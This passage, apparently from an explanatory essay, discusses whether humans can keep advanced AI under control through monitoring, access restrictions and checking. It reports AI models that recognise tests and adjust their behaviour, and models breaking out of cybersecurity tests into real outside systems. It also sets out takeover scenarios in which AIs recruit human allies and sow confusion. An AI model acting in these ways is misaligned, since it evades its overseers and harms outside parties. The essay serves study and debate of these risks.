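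AI can help with the checking too. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using language models as judges, and having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. This can work where checking the work is much easier than doing it, as with a mathematical proof. It is riskier where checking requires understanding a complicated plan, because a simple model may miss the problem, and a copy of the model being checked is likely to make the same mistake.

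Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to favour good control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Self-driving cars are a good example. Waymo, known for caution, became the leader in safety, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. But a crash is easy to see and to blame on somebody, whereas a company may not notice its agents becoming slightly less careful each month. Some of the harm may also fall on people who aren't its customers. Both problems are reasons for the regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor want alongside market pressure.

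### Control without alignment

The AI Futures Project agrees that auditing, monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is close to human level. In the group's scenario of the future, even a mediocre control system gives people some of the time they need to survive. But the group expects such measures to fail against systems much more capable than people, unless those systems are also aligned.

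The computer scientist James Mickens jokingly divides the enemies of computer security into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else. In his joke, a good password stops everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. Ordinary security assumes that the defenders' spam filter isn't plotting against them, that attackers have limited resources, and that even a hacker who escapes arrest can't abolish the laws against hacking. A hostile superintelligence might violate all three assumptions. Intelligence agencies also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent worry for AI is alignment.

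The comparison is useful, but restricting access can still help. Intelligence agencies also limit what each employee can see, because they can't be certain who is loyal. The comparison also assumes that the attacker is far more capable than the defender, as Mossad would be. That gap won't appear if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people with AI will keep up. Their case depends partly on limits to what any AI could do, and it is weaker now that AI matches top forecasters and has been more persuasive than ordinary people in a quiz with money at stake.

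The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is pessimistic for a more general reason. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) quotes him as saying that nature has few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton compares human supervision of superintelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

Human institutions give people some control over experts who know more than they do. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, and elected politicians often know less about war than the generals they command. They stay in charge because other surgeons can inspect the work, courts can punish negligence, and soldiers obey the law, not only their commanders. All of these checks need someone who understands the work and is independent of the person being checked. If only another AI can understand an AI's work, people need a reason to trust that second AI.

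Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, says that AI systems can recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Auditors therefore learn less from a good test result about what a system will do in ordinary use. Car makers have done something similar with emissions tests, and regulators responded by also measuring cars on the road. But an AI with much more access in use than in the test could do serious damage before auditors had measurements from ordinary use.

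### The incidents of 2026

Access restrictions failed several times in 2026 during tests of how dangerous AI was. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

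An OpenAI model likewise got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* discusses whether the people running the test were careless or something is badly wrong with how such models behave. The more careful the operators were, the more worrying the model is. Mowshowitz answers that both explanations are true, and that people should be grateful the failure appeared in a form that is easy to prevent.

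The incidents partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, since better-isolated tests would have prevented many of them without any advance in alignment. But the companies involved know AI better than almost anyone, and they still gave models access by mistake. Human hackers also break into companies, so AI didn't need to exceed the limits of human thinking to do it. Roughly human ability was enough when a system had too much access and was bad at recognizing what it shouldn't do.

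Access controls also have to keep outsiders away from the models. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that, according to Christiano, "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano expects the security problems to take at least months to fix, possibly six to twelve. Even if a company stops using an AI that turns out to be dangerous, it can't stop a thief from running a stolen copy.

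### Danger from very many human-level AIs

Holden Karnofsky, who was director of AI strategy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that people wouldn't be safe even if AI never became much cleverer than they are. He imagines AIs with human-like skills that want to disempower humanity. If their population is about as large as humanity's, he writes, "we've got a civilization-level problem". Their numbers could make them dangerous even if they never had an idea that a person couldn't have.

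Karnofsky's scenario involves hundreds of millions of AIs. By the earlier estimate, one developer's chips could do as much thinking as about 3.5 million people, or 0.04% of the world's population. But a group much smaller than humanity can still be dangerous. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 British people were able to rule nearly 300 million Indians because they were organised, had better weapons and employed very large numbers of Indian soldiers and officials.

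AIs without bodies would also need people to act for them, at least until there were enough robots. Gibbs reports that Christiano told his audience in Toronto an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. It could also confuse people about whether AI, a technology company or the government was to blame for an emergency. None of this is beyond ordinary human ability, since political movements and spies already do it.

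Others think such stories make it look too easy to turn capability into power. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that Karnofsky's version, in which AIs employed as researchers turn on their employer, leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of the real world. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks seizing military power would be much harder than people in AI safety suggest. He is responding to Cotra's scenario, in which agents gradually take over running an AI company, and governments and armies come to depend on them. Steckler is more worried about poorly controlled AI in military settings, which could do enormous harm without taking over.

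These objections are strongest against a sudden revolt by AIs that control only computers, because armies have their own networks, procedures and commanders, and rival countries would have their own AIs. The objections are weaker if people first hand over the work themselves, as in Cotra's scenario. An army that can't operate without its AI has already given up much of its power, even if its generals are still formally in command.

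There are also far fewer independent parties than copies. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo points out that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three AIs, so "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. Ten million people rarely all want the same thing, and some of them will report a conspiracy, but if one copy of an AI has a harmful goal, the others probably have it too. However, a fault that auditors find in one copy is also likely to be in all of them, so the developer can correct it everywhere at once, which is impossible with a human workforce.

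### Christiano's warning

In a series of lectures in November 2026, Christiano forecast a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems that pursue goals would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his estimate for the next year alone as about 10%.

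Unlike Karnofsky's argument, Christiano's forecast depends heavily on how far AI surpasses humans. He starts from a reasonable chance that AI will be "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year, and he puts the chance of superintelligence in that time at perhaps one in three if developers don't slow down. People who think AI will stay near human level have no reason to accept his 10%, but they could still accept his points about stolen models and human allies, which also apply to human-level AI.

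Paul Christiano's main short-term worry is that automation will rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of labour in AI research, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company whose research staff grew tenfold overnight would struggle to supervise them, even if none was a genius. If those researchers also built cleverer successors, managers would have less and less time to learn how each new system behaved.

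Christiano therefore wants developers to slow down immediately, while they still can. He told the Toronto audience that "our brakes are not good enough", and that they need to improve before anyone trains larger and smarter models. Narayanan and Kapoor also want safeguards, such as circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. But they reject drastic measures based on the fear of superintelligence, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, but Christiano thinks the most important changes could happen inside AI companies within months, before most institutions have had to deal with them.

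People's ability to control AI might matter less if AI reliably had good intentions. Patel reports that one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and Erdil in November was how AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them. They also disagreed about how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. This is some evidence that more powerful AIs would treat people well, since a system that behaves well in millions of conversations has probably learned something about how to behave. But people can be polite to customers and still abuse great power once they have it, and no AI has yet had that kind of power.

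### Would human-like AI be easier to check?

Control should be easier if AI keeps thinking roughly as people do. An expert could read its reasons, recognise a familiar mistake and ask about it. If an AI recommends a change to a power grid for reasons that no engineer can follow, the operator has to approve it blindly or give up the benefit. If engineers can follow the reasons, the operator can instead spend a week checking whether they are good.

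Developers could try to keep AI understandable by rewarding a model for steps that people can follow as well as for good results. But such a model might never find the best methods, just as raters who trusted only professional moves would have held back AlphaGo Zero. A company that trained its models this way could also lose customers to one that didn't, so the approach is easier to defend as a rule for every developer than as a choice for one.

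Thinking like a person doesn't guarantee good intentions. Hinton says that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "very different things", and human criminals are a good example. People understand how fraud works and still fall for it. A model that learns from human text also doesn't necessarily work like a human inside, as the spiral-shaped curves in Claude show. A model's written explanation may be easy to follow but leave out part of how it reached its answer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

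Even perfectly human reasoning can be too long for people to check, but AI can help by shortening it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 500 lines a day, a mathematician would need 95 years to read the original and about five months to read the shorter version. Proof-checking software can confirm that both versions prove the same theorem. No such software can confirm that an AI's ten-page version of a 10,000-page power grid plan keeps everything the operator needs to know.
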